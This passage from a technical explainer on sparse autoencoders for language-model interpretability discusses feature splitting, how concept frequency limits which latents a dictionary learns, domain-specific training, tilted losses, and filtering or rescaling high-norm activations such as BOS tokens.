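Feature A from the earlier example fires on 10% of tokens with size 2, so it is worth 0.4. Suppose that it has two equally common versions, and that their directions have a cosine similarity of $c$. The best single latent points halfway between them and captures a fraction $(1+c)/2$ of the squared length. One latent for each version captures all of it, so the split saves

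$$\text{gain from the split} = p\,a^2\,\frac{1-c}{2}$$

With $c = 0.9$, the single latent captures 95% of the 0.4, so the split lowers the loss by the remaining 5%, or 0.02. A first latent for feature B, the rare concept that fires on 0.01% of tokens with size 10, lowers the loss by 0.01. The loss therefore falls further if the next latent goes to a second version of A, even though the dictionary has no latent for B.

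Each split halves the frequency of the pieces, so the gains shrink. Splitting one half of A again, at the same similarity, saves 0.01, which ties with B. A rarer feature, of size 10 and firing on one token in 100,000, would get its first latent only after A had 32, if every split kept a cosine of 0.9.

Bricken and colleagues call this pattern feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One fired preferentially on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

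### Hundreds of latents for "the"

Feature splitting is most visible with common words. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text, such as physics or mathematics. They found the same pattern for "a", "of" and full stops. They hadn't expected these latents, which they call token-in-context features.

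A dictionary could represent "the" in a physics text with two latents, one for the word and one for the subject (a compositional code), or with one latent for the pair (a local code). With 1,000 common words and 1,000 subjects, the compositional code needs 2,000 latents and the local code needs a million. A sparsity penalty still favors the local code, because it depends on the latents active on a token and not on the size of the dictionary. For the two versions of A above, the local code uses one latent with value 2. The compositional code uses a value of 1.95 for the shared part and 0.45 for the context, for a total of 2.40, so its L1 penalty is 20% higher. Under TopK, the compositional code uses two of the $k$ active latents instead of one.

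Bricken and colleagues accept that their L1 penalty may push the dictionary too far towards local codes. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* supports this by showing that, in a toy model with two hidden dimensions and known features, autoencoders learn common combinations of features instead of the individual features.

They suspect, however, that the language model also uses a local code to some extent. Their model has only one layer, so each latent adds more or less directly to the scores of possible next tokens. If the model stored "the" and physics separately, the two contributions would add up, raising the scores of every word that tends to follow "the" and every word common in physics. The model can favour the physics nouns that follow "the" more sharply only if it has a separate vector for the pair. The split latents do favour different nouns. A general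 latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the scores of "denominator" and "theorem", while the finer ones raise "classifier" for machine learning, "subgroup" for abstract algebra and "spacetime" for gravitation.

To partly separate what the model learned from the effect of token counts, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many latents still responded to single tokens, such as "file" or a full stop. The others fired on sets of text that were hard to interpret. So single-token latents arise even when the model has learned nothing, but latents for interpretable contexts depend on its training.

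The two explanations are compatible. A split can lower the error only if the activations for "the" differ between contexts, and that difference must come from the model. Frequency and the sparsity rule then determine whether the dictionary uses latents to represent the difference. Nobody has settled whether the activation for "the" in physics text is more than the sum of a part for "the" and a part for physics. If it is only the sum, two separate latents reconstruct it as well as a single latent for "the" in physics, and a better training method might find them.

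### A lookup table for tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, blame the imbalance in the training text. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, many short n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) are over a million times as common as an arbitrary one. An activation depends heavily on the last few tokens. In GPT-2 small, the last three are usually enough to approximate it, even in deep layers. An autoencoder therefore receives nearly the same activation each time a common phrase appears.

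In a public set of GPT-2 dictionaries, an estimated 35% to 45% of the latents mostly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The reconstruction error for a single token falls as the token becomes more frequent, as expected from the weighting by $p$. Common tokens also activate fewer latents.

Their remedy is to give the decoder the current token directly. It adds a vector from a table with one entry per vocabulary item:

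$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

where $t$ is the token. The encoder doesn't change. The split of the variance into two parts shows what the table can take over. If $\mu_t$ is the average activation on token $t$, and $p_t$ its frequency, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2 = \sum_t p_t \lVert \mu_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu_t \rVert^2$$

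The first term is again frequency times squared size, with "the current token is $t$" as the feature. A lookup table over tokens can remove this term entirely without using any latents, leaving only the variation between occurrences of the same token.

The table should also weaken the incentive for local codes. For feature A, it supplies the shared part, so the latents only have to add the context. A latent for physics can now do that alone, with a value of 0.45, and the same latent works for every other word in a physics text, but only if the context adds roughly the same vector to different words.

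Dooms and Wilhelm initialize each table entry to half the token's activation directly after BOS, where it has no other context, and train the table with a learning rate up to 100 times the usual one. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, autoencoders with tables needed about 25% fewer active latents than ordinary TopK autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction quality. They also matched the ordinary autoencoders' final scores 6 to 10 times sooner, although the table adds 3% to 5% to training time.

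On Pythia-1.4B, replacing activations with their reconstructions raises the language model's prediction error. The table cut this increase from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12, from 8.1% to 5.5% at layer 16 and from 15.5% to 12.1% at layer 20. The relative reduction shrinks with depth, from 41% to 22%. These autoencoders were undertrained, on only 70 million tokens, though those without the table showed no sign of catching up.

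The comparison makes the table look slightly better than it is, because L0 doesn't count the table entry that every token uses. The table is also larger than these dictionaries, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 vocabulary items and the dictionaries have 12,288 latents.

The evidence that the latents improve is weaker. With a table, fewer than 5% of latents activated on any single token given alone. In a blind comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents from each dictionary for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. With a table, the average score rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK and from 1.1 to 2.9 for L1. They call these scores preliminary. One L1 autoencoder in the reconstruction comparison also had a table that was left untrained by mistake, and it may be the same one they scored by hand. Many of the new latents respond to pairs of words, such as "shown that" and "found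 that", so the table seems to have moved some of the problem from single tokens to longer phrases.

*Tokenized SAEs infusing per token biases*, a forum post on the same work, reports that the part of the activation that encodes the current token is still prominent in Gemma 2B, even though the model's larger size could in principle have made it depend less on that token.

### How rare a concept can be and still get a latent

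A dictionary leaves out the rare concepts that lose this competition. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the middle layer's residual stream with an L1 penalty.

Larger dictionaries split old features and added new ones. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

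To check for a particular concept, "Scaling Monosemanticity" gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five strongest latents on the last token. The model then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation identified the concept specifically. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a corresponding latent in the largest dictionary.

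They then repeated the check for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the training data. Frequent concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones nearly never did. The frequency at which the chance passes 50% was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

$$p_{50} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

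| Latents | Dead | Live | Frequency with an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | slightly below 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |

Multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of live latents makes the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but its threshold is only about 11 times lower because many of its latents are dead. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

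Templeton and colleagues suggest a connection with Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary held the $N$ most frequent features, the rarest would then have a frequency proportional to $1/N$. That explains why the curves line up, but not why the constant is so close to one. The constant also depends on the counting method. Searching for a concept's name misses passages that describe the concept without naming it, and counts the verb "lead" as a mention of the metal.

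A more serious difficulty is that the autoencoders' training text closely resembled the language model's. If the model rarely read about an element, it may represent the element weakly, and then the latent is missing partly because $a$ is small. Templeton and colleagues say that they cannot tell how much of the effect comes from this weak representation and how much from the element's rarity in the autoencoders' training text. They also point out that other latents can jointly represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York State would together identify New York City.

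### Common features that absorb latents

When Michaud and colleagues simulated this competition with their allocation model, the most frequent feature took nearly all the latents in the dictionary. That feature was a manifold, meaning that its values lie on a curve or surface instead of a single line.

The general version keeps the same frequencies, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, but lets every feature's remaining loss fall as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. The best allocation gives all features the same marginal gain, so $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is constant and

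$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

If $D(N)$ is the number of features that get at least one latent, two cases follow:

$$D(N) \propto N \ \text{ if } \alpha < \beta, \qquad D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} \ \text{ if } \beta < \alpha$$

When $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. A growing share of the latents goes to finer pieces of common features when $\beta$ is smaller. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, the number of features discovered grows as the dictionary size to the power 0.7, so making the dictionary ten times as large yields only about five times as many features.

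The falling threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't distinguish the harmless case from the other, because the threshold falls as dictionaries grow in both. In this scaling model, the frequency of the rarest discovered feature falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the harmless case and as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the other. A threshold proportional to $1/N$ is therefore equally consistent with a very small $\alpha$, as under Zipf's law, and a very small $\beta$, where the pile-up is worst.

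Direct estimates of $\alpha$ are also unreliable. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire and measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on logarithmic axes. They took these to mean that $\alpha$ is between 0.5 and 0.7. But by their own formula, the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would put $\alpha$ between about −0.4 and −0.3 and rule out the pile-up for any positive $\beta$. The corrected values may also be wrong, because latents are a distorted sample of features. If many latents share a feature, each one fires on only a fraction of the feature's tokens, which flattens the curve.

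To estimate $\beta$, they trained autoencoders on points spread over the surface of a sphere. With 6 to 8 dimensions, $\beta$ was roughly 0.05, and the loss kept falling until at least 10,000 latents were on one sphere. When the points' distance from the centre varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss levelled off at only about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. They think this result is probably the strongest argument against a pile-up in practice.

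They also checked whether many decoder directions nearly coincided, as they would if thousands of latents shared one feature with few dimensions. Few directions did in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Some of these dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, but in the one dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. This is decent evidence against extreme tiling in those dictionaries, but the check wouldn't detect milder splits, such as the two versions of A with their cosine of 0.9.

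### Training on one subject

One way to get latents for rare concepts is to train the autoencoder on text where those concepts are more common. If feature B is a medical concept that is 100 times as common in medical text, its worth there rises from 0.01 to 1, more than twice that of A. This also helps with the question left open by the Claude 3 Sonnet study, because the new text changes how often features occur but not how the fixed language model represents them.

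*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 20 of the two smaller Gemma-2 models, using 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). The dictionaries had between 16,384 and about a million latents. At every sparsity level, they explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries.

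O'Neill and colleagues also tested how well a linear function of the activation predicts the autoencoder's error. If the dictionary misses a feature that has its own direction, that feature remains in the error and a linear function can recover some of it. The medical dictionaries had smaller and less predictable errors, which suggests that they missed fewer such features.

Their examples show the same shift. The medical dictionaries had latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and injuries to the femur. The Gemma Scope latents they list for comparison include ones for "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". These are selected examples, though, and the medical list also includes a latent for conjunctions and prepositions.

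About 94% of the examples come from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, so some of the gain may come from learning what exam questions look like.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, guarded against this with a second test set in a different format. They began with a general autoencoder for Gemma-2B with 16,384 latents and a 9,200-token sample of physics text. They used a retrieval system to select 13.9 million tokens of OpenWebText similar in meaning to the sample, and trained the autoencoder on these for another 1,000 steps. They trained the control autoencoder further on all of OpenWebText.

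At equal sparsity, reconstructions from the specialised autoencoder disturbed the language model less on both physics papers and physics instructions. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by keyword, especially on the instructions. Repeated passes over the small physics sample helped on the papers but hurt on the instructions, and the medical result might contain the same kind of overfitting to format. The specialised dictionary also had latents for more of the rare tokens in the papers, where a token counted as covered if it was among the ten that some latent raises most. So changing the autoencoder's training text changes which rare concepts get latents, even when the language model is held fixed.

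They also tested whether the method could help remove gender bias from a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender. Removing the latents that carry gender from its input should correct this. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 24.4% to 76.0% when they removed latents from general dictionaries, and to 88.5% with specialised ones. But when they retrained the classifier after the removal, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%, so the specialised dictionaries made little difference. When they cut the dictionaries to an eighth of their width before specialisation, accuracy after retraining was 57.1% with general dictionaries and 88.5% with specialised ones. Specialisation therefore seems to help most when the dictionary has few latents.

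A specialised dictionary still follows the same loss, so within medicine or physics the common features still come first.

### Tilting the loss towards badly rebuilt tokens

Muhamed and colleagues also changed how the loss averages over tokens. If $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on token $i$ in a batch of $N$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\eta L_i}\right)$$

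As $\eta$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As $\eta$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Differentiating it gives a weighted sum of the tokens' gradients, with weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta L_j}}$$

Tokens with a high loss therefore dominate the updates. The hope is that these include tokens that express rare concepts, because the dictionary hasn't learned to reconstruct those concepts yet.

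They first tested this on a one-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, using only 64 latents and $\eta = 10^9$. This tilt puts nearly all the weight on the single worst example in each batch. It lowered the maximum error on rare tokens and made their errors less variable, but raised the average error slightly. The decoder directions also spread out more. Explaining their variance took 40 principal components, compared with 21 for the ordinary loss.

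In the physics experiment, the specialised dictionaries covered a larger share of rare tokens as the tilt increased. Another language model's descriptions of the latents also became better at predicting where the latents would fire. At the usual sparsity levels, the reconstructions disturbed Gemma-2B about as much as before, but at very low or very high L0, training sometimes ended with a higher average loss or many inactive latents. The tilted latents tended to be broader. Muhamed and colleagues consider this useful for detecting rare concepts but less useful for precise control. The gain on the biographies came from the ordinary loss, without tilt.

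A high loss can also come from a large norm. In the earlier batch of 999 tokens with norm 1 and one with norm 100, the relative squared errors are 20% and 1%, respectively. Without the sparsity penalty, the loss is 0.2 on each small token and 100 on the large one. The ordinary average gives each token's gradient a weight of 0.1%. A mild tilt of $\eta = 0.1$ raises the large token's weight to 96%, even though its relative error is by far the smallest.

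Features A, B and C show the same tradeoff. A token has an error of 4 if its reconstruction omits A, 100 if it omits B, and 10,000 if it omits C, which behaves like a massive activation. At $\eta = 0.1$, a token missing A contributes $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, and one missing B contributes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. After multiplying by their frequencies, B outweighs A by a factor of 15, whereas A outweighed B by a factor of 40 under the ordinary loss. The tilt therefore helps B, but a token missing C contributes $e^{1000}$, which makes everything else irrelevant until the dictionary reconstructs C very accurately. The tilt also doesn't help a rare concept of the same size as A, because omitting it produces the same error of 4.

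The published comparisons group tokens by frequency, not norm, so they don't show how much of the extra weight went to high-norm tokens. Dividing each token's squared error by its squared norm before applying the tilt would remove the extra weight due to norm. In the example, the losses would then be 0.2 and 0.01, and at $\eta = 10$ the high-norm token's weight would fall to about 0.015%.

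## Leaving out the first position and other high-norm tokens

The simplest way to stop a few huge activations from dominating the loss is to leave them out of training. This also removes them from the batch ranking, where they would otherwise take up most of the active latents. For released dictionaries, developers choose which tokens to drop by either the token's identity or its norm.

### Rules by identity and rules by norm

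*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models. The team left out BOS tokens, end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens and padding (filler that brings short texts up to a common length), both when they collected activations and when they computed scores. According to Delisle and Tan, Llama Scope and the newer Gemma Scope 2 also exclude these tokens. A similar method drops the first position of every text, whatever token is there.

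The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, dropped activations with extremely large norms, wherever they occurred, to keep training stable. The team met them most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of an input, but did not publish the cutoff. A common way to set one is to compare each norm with the median and keep token $t$ only if

$$\lVert x_t \rVert \le c \cdot \mathrm{median}_s\, \lVert x_s \rVert$$

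for some constant $c$. The median works well here because a few enormous values barely move it.

Excluding tokens by identity requires no measurements and drops the same tokens at every layer. Excluding them by norm requires a sample of activations from each layer, but it also removes high-norm tokens that nobody expected.

### When dropping the first position is enough

Delisle and Tan computed PC1's share of the variance on up to 128 pieces of text, each at most 128 tokens long. They then dropped tokens and fitted PC1 again.

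| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

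Dropping the first position solves the problem in GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1-8B with BOS, but does almost nothing in Qwen or the Pythia models. The reason is easier to see from the ratio of the variance along PC1 to the variance outside it. If a filter removes a fraction $q$ of the variance along PC1 and leaves the rest alone, the share changes from $w$ to $w'$ according to

$$\frac{w'}{1-w'} = (1-q)\,\frac{w}{1-w}$$

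In Qwen this ratio falls from about 770 to 310, so first positions account for about 60% of the variance along PC1 and later positions account for the rest. To bring PC1's share down to 10%, a filter would have to remove 99.99% of the variance along PC1. A rule that filters tokens by position therefore fails even if only a small fraction of the massive activations occur later in the text. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, some occur at the first full stop or newline.

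In Llama-3.1-8B, this depends heavily on whether the tokeniser adds BOS at the front. With BOS, nearly all the variance along PC1 comes from the first position. Without it, about a fifth comes from later positions, which is enough to keep PC1's share above 90%.

In Gemma-2-2B, the massive activations seem to depend on BOS itself, since PC1 holds only 9% of the variance when BOS is missing. But dropping the first position lowers the share only to 66.7%, probably because of padding. Delisle and Tan dropped position zero of the array, and if the padding is on the left, BOS is at position zero only in pieces that fill all 128 places. Judging by their token counts, about 50 of the 128 pieces did. Removing 50 of 128 BOS tokens should lower the share to 66.5%, close to the measured value. When they raised the limit to 512 tokens, which no piece reached, dropping position zero changed nothing. A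 rule that drops tokens by position therefore has to count from the first real token.

GPT-2's tokeniser adds no BOS by default, so a rule that drops only special tokens would leave the model's massive activations in the training data.

An exclusion rule that works for one generation of models may also fail on the next. For the Gemma Scope dictionaries on Gemma 2, Delisle and Tan's ratios of content FVU to total FVU imply that PC1 held only about 5% of the variance on the remaining tokens in most early and late layers. For the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries on Gemma-3-1B, the ratios imply that PC1 still held a little over half at layers 7 and 13.

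### How far the cutoff matters

The Qwen Team did not publish its cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on the dictionaries for Qwen3-8B. The table shows the results for the dictionaries with 50 active latents.

| Layer | Cutoff (× median) | Tokens removed | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | 0% | 99.7% | 1.02 | 178 | 175 |
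| 7 | 5, 10 or 20 | 0.80% | 2.9% | 0.240 | 0.247 | 1.03 |
| 18 | none | 0% | 99.1% | 0.225 | 20.8 | 92 |
| 18 | 5, 10 or 20 | 0.82% | 2.5% | 0.329 | 0.337 | 1.03 |
| 30 | none | 0% | 75.0% | 0.074 | 0.295 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 5 or 10 | 0.82% | 8% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 1.09 |
| 30 | 20 | 0% | 74.9% | 0.074 | 0.295 | 4.0 |

At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs remove the same share of tokens and give the same scores, so essentially no activations have norms between 5 and 20 times the median. At layer 30, the outliers have norms between 10 and 20 times the median, so the 20-times cutoff misses them. The norms of ordinary activations tend to grow with depth while those of massive activations stay nearly constant, so a multiple that works in the middle of a model can fail near the end.

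Each piece of text has 128 tokens, so first tokens make up 0.78% of all tokens, slightly less than the share removed. Most of the removed tokens are probably first tokens, as the Qwen Team found. If the rest, about 0.02% of all tokens, are equally large tokens at later positions, then by the formula above, dropping only first positions would still leave PC1 with nearly 90% of the variance at layer 7.

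### What the autoencoder does on tokens it never saw

Without a filter, the dictionary for layer 7 does worse than the mean baseline, with a total FVU above 1. About half of its squared error lies outside PC1, in directions that hold only 0.3% of the variance, so on the excluded tokens it must be adding large components that the activations don't have.

This follows from how the encoder works. Suppose that 64 active latents each have a cosine of $c$ with the direction of a massive activation, and that their encoder rows equal their decoder directions. On an activation of length $M$, each latent takes the value $cM$ and contributes $c^2 M$ along that direction. Together they contribute $64c^2 M$, which is the correct length $M$ when $c = 0.125$ but $2.56M$ when $c = 0.2$. The latents also add components in other directions, and these may not cancel. Training on ordinary tokens does nothing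 to prevent these errors.

Delisle and Tan then trained their own autoencoders, leaving out activations whose distance from the mean was more than ten times the median. The table compares these with autoencoders trained without the filter, and the filtered result is second in each pair. Prediction error is the language model's error when it runs on the reconstructions.

| Model | Total FVU, all tokens | Prediction error, all tokens (nats) | Content FVU, kept tokens |
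|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.004 → 3.53 | 4.11 → 5.32 | 0.136 → 0.134 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.009 → 0.080 | 3.20 → 3.50 | 0.229 → 0.228 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 → 0.315 | 2.50 → 2.87 | 0.278 → 0.343 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.044 → 6.44 | 3.04 → 3.77 | 0.198 → 0.195 |

Anyone who puts a filtered autoencoder into a running model should pass the excluded tokens through unchanged:

$$\tilde{x}_t = \begin{cases} \hat{x}_t & \text{if token } t \text{ passes the filter} \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

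The language model then receives its massive values unchanged. The latent values on those tokens are meaningless, so lists of top-activating examples, ablation and steering should all leave those tokens out. With the PC1 bypass, the autoencoder remains usable on every token.

On the kept tokens, filtering lowered content FVU by only 0.4% to 1.5% in three models. Filtering would probably have helped more if massive tokens had been using dictionary capacity needed for ordinary text. The comparison covers only reconstruction, so filtering may still change which latents appear most important.

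In Qwen, content FVU on the kept tokens rose by 23%. The reason isn't clear, but the mean could be part of the problem. If 3% of tokens have a length of 10,000 in one direction, they shift the mean by 300 in that direction, leaving every ordinary token about 300 away from it. The published scores show signs of such an offset. On Qwen's kept tokens, at least 95% of the squared distance from the training mean lies along PC1. In GPT-2 it is at least 30%, although no direction holds more than 4% of the variance once first positions are removed.

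The autoencoder's bias could absorb a constant offset, but the bias learns slowly. At Delisle and Tan's learning rate, a bias entry can move by roughly 6 during training. Latents would have to reconstruct the rest of the offset on every token, which might be why 27 of the 64 active latents on ordinary Qwen tokens partly align with PC1. The unfiltered autoencoder has the same offset, so the offset can't fully explain why filtering made things worse, but it is still a good reason to recompute the mean after filtering.

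### How the choice of tokens changes a score

Filtering tokens only at evaluation can change a dictionary's score substantially. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 autoencoders trained without filtering explain 99.6% of the variance on all tokens but 90.6% on tokens below the norm cutoff, while content FVU is 0.136 in both cases. Explained variance falls because removing the high-norm tokens shrinks the denominator of total FVU much more than the numerator.

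Excluding tokens by position has the same effect. For a released Pythia-160M dictionary, scored on 128-token pieces, leaving out the first position raised total FVU from 0.024 to 0.040, but content FVU only from 0.194 to 0.203. Total FVU is therefore not comparable between collections that use different masks, even for the same model and layer.

Researchers can also exclude positions without meaning to. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, published twelve dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty on 300 million tokens of web text. GPT-2 small has a prediction error of about 3.3 nats on this text, and Bloom reported that it stayed below 3.6 with reconstructed activations. A commenter who tested two of the dictionaries with separate code got very different results:

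| Layer | Prediction error, Bloom | Prediction error, commenter | Variance explained, Bloom | Variance explained, commenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 5.95 | 98.4% | 92% |
| 7 | 3.45 | 4.29 | 93.1% | 82% |

Bloom and the commenter publicly discussed possible causes of the gap. Including padding tokens in the average could have made the error look too small, and the two evaluations used different text. Bloom's code also didn't subtract the mean when computing the variance, which inflates variance explained. But Bloom's scores barely changed when recalculated with the mean subtracted, and a gap remained when the commenter switched to the same web text.

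Logan Riggs, another researcher, found that the main cause was text length. Bloom had evaluated the dictionaries on pieces of 128 tokens, while the commenter had used longer texts, and the reconstructions became much worse past position 128. When the commenter kept to 128 tokens, their prediction errors matched Bloom's.

GPT-2 adds a separately learned vector for each position, so activations at later positions probably contain directions that were absent from these autoencoders' training data. The commenter's dictionary for Pythia-70M, which encodes position differently, did not get worse on longer texts. Variance explained also falls on longer texts because first positions make up a smaller share of the tokens. The commenter suggested reporting the prediction error both at the training length and at arbitrary lengths.

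### Special tokens in chat models

Leaving out BOS loses little, because its activation at the first position is the same vector in every text and contains no information about what follows.

Chat models use other special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These markers can attend to all the text before them, so their activations can carry information about the conversation. A rule that drops every special token would discard that information.

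In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead trained autoencoders on complete conversations, including the markers. Their method, FAST, processes each conversation separately. The usual practice is to join texts and cut them into blocks of equal length, which lets tokens attend to unrelated text before them.

At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty trained using FAST had about 23 times lower squared error on special tokens than one trained on blocks of general text. Its error was only 1.8 times lower than that of one trained on blocks made from the same conversations. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on chat data, which contains the special tokens, and a smaller part came from keeping conversations separate. Even with FAST, special tokens remained harder to reconstruct than other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their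 error was about five times the average.

Li and colleagues then steered the models with latents that respond strongly to the markers. They added each latent's decoder direction to the activations on 1,010 instructions, at strengths between 15 and 200. Strengths of 15 to 50 made the answers more relevant and engaging, while strengths above 100 made them repetitive. They conclude that these latents encode essential reasoning capabilities.

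The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. It shows that the model responds to steering along a direction, but not that the latent's value on a marker varies with the conversation. The main text also describes no comparison with equally strong steering along unrelated latents, and that steering might improve answers too. The result is still a reasonable argument against dropping chat markers by default. If their norms are ordinary, they don't distort the loss, so excluding them would help little.

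### Choosing a filter from a norm histogram

These results suggest the following procedure for each layer:

1. Run the language model on a sample of the text you plan to use, with the same BOS, padding and length settings. Record each activation's norm, its token, and its position counted from the first real token.
2. Divide the norms by their median and plot a histogram with a logarithmic horizontal axis. If there is no separate group far to the right, don't filter.
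3. If there is one, put the cutoff in the empty gap. Check that halving or doubling it removes nearly the same tokens.
4. Look at what lies above the cutoff. If it is all BOS, or all first positions, a rule by identity or position will do the same job more simply. Otherwise filter by norm.
5. Recompute the mean and PC1's share on the tokens that remain. If PC1 still dominates, ordinary tokens vary along it too, and removing more of them won't help. Bypassing PC1 is then a better choice.
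6. Apply the same mask in training and scoring, and pass excluded tokens through unchanged. Publish the cutoff and the fraction of tokens removed along with the scores.

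## Rescaling and whitening the activations

A filter gives a few tokens no weight and leaves the rest alone. Rescaling keeps every token and changes the units in which the loss measures its error. Most versions replace the squared error on token $t$ with

$$e_t^\top G_t\, e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the error in the original units and $G_t$ is a matrix of weights. If $G_t$ is the same multiple of the identity matrix for every token, all the relative weights stay as they were. A multiple that differs between tokens reweights tokens, and a matrix that treats directions differently reweights directions.

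### One number for every token

Lieberum and colleagues divided all the activations from a given place in the model by one constant $C$, chosen so that the mean squared norm is one. The constant cancels from every token's share of the loss:

$$\left\lVert \frac{x_t}{C} - \frac{\hat{x}_t}{C} \right\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}{C^2}$$

$$\text{share}_t = \frac{\lVert e_t \rVert^2 / C^2}{\sum_s \lVert e_s \rVert^2 / C^2} = \frac{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}{\sum_s \lVert e_s \rVert^2}$$

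It cancels from each direction's share in the same way.

The constant $C$ does change the balance between the squared error and the sparsity penalty. Making all activations ten times as large multiplies the squared error by 100 and an L1 penalty by 10, but doesn't change the number of active latents. The same coefficient is then effectively ten times weaker for an L1 penalty and a hundred times weaker for Gemma Scope's penalty, which counts active latents. Activation norms differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so Lieberum and colleagues scaled them to make the same coefficients work more reliably across the model. After training, they multiplied the biases and thresholds by $C$ and adjusted the encoder bias to get an ordinary autoencoder for raw activations with the same decoder directions.

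A few large tokens can distort $C$. With 999 tokens of norm 1 and one of norm 100, the mean squared norm is about 11 and $C$ is 3.3. Compared with the same data without the large token, a feature must be 3.3 times as large before using a latent for it lowers the loss at the same coefficient. Gemma Scope avoids this by leaving out BOS tokens.

Averaging the squared error over the $d$ coordinates instead of summing it is another fixed rescaling. This is why *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the shrinkage from an L1 penalty with coefficient $c$ as $cd/2$, while the derivation with a summed error gives $\lambda/2$. The two are equal when $\lambda = cd$.

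Delisle and Tan provide some evidence that fixed scaling does not solve the problems PC1 causes. They trained crosscoders, which rebuild two sets of activations from one set of latents, on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B. With a shared scale for both sets, about 3% of the 50 most important latents had a match in another run. That share was 2% to 3% with separate scales and 83% to 93% when they removed PC1 from both sets.

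Some training code divides the squared error by the variance of the current batch, which is again the same number for every token in the batch. The error then no longer depends on the activations' scale, but an L1 penalty still grows with it. Activations ten times as large therefore make the penalty ten times stronger relative to the error, whereas without the division they would make it ten times weaker.

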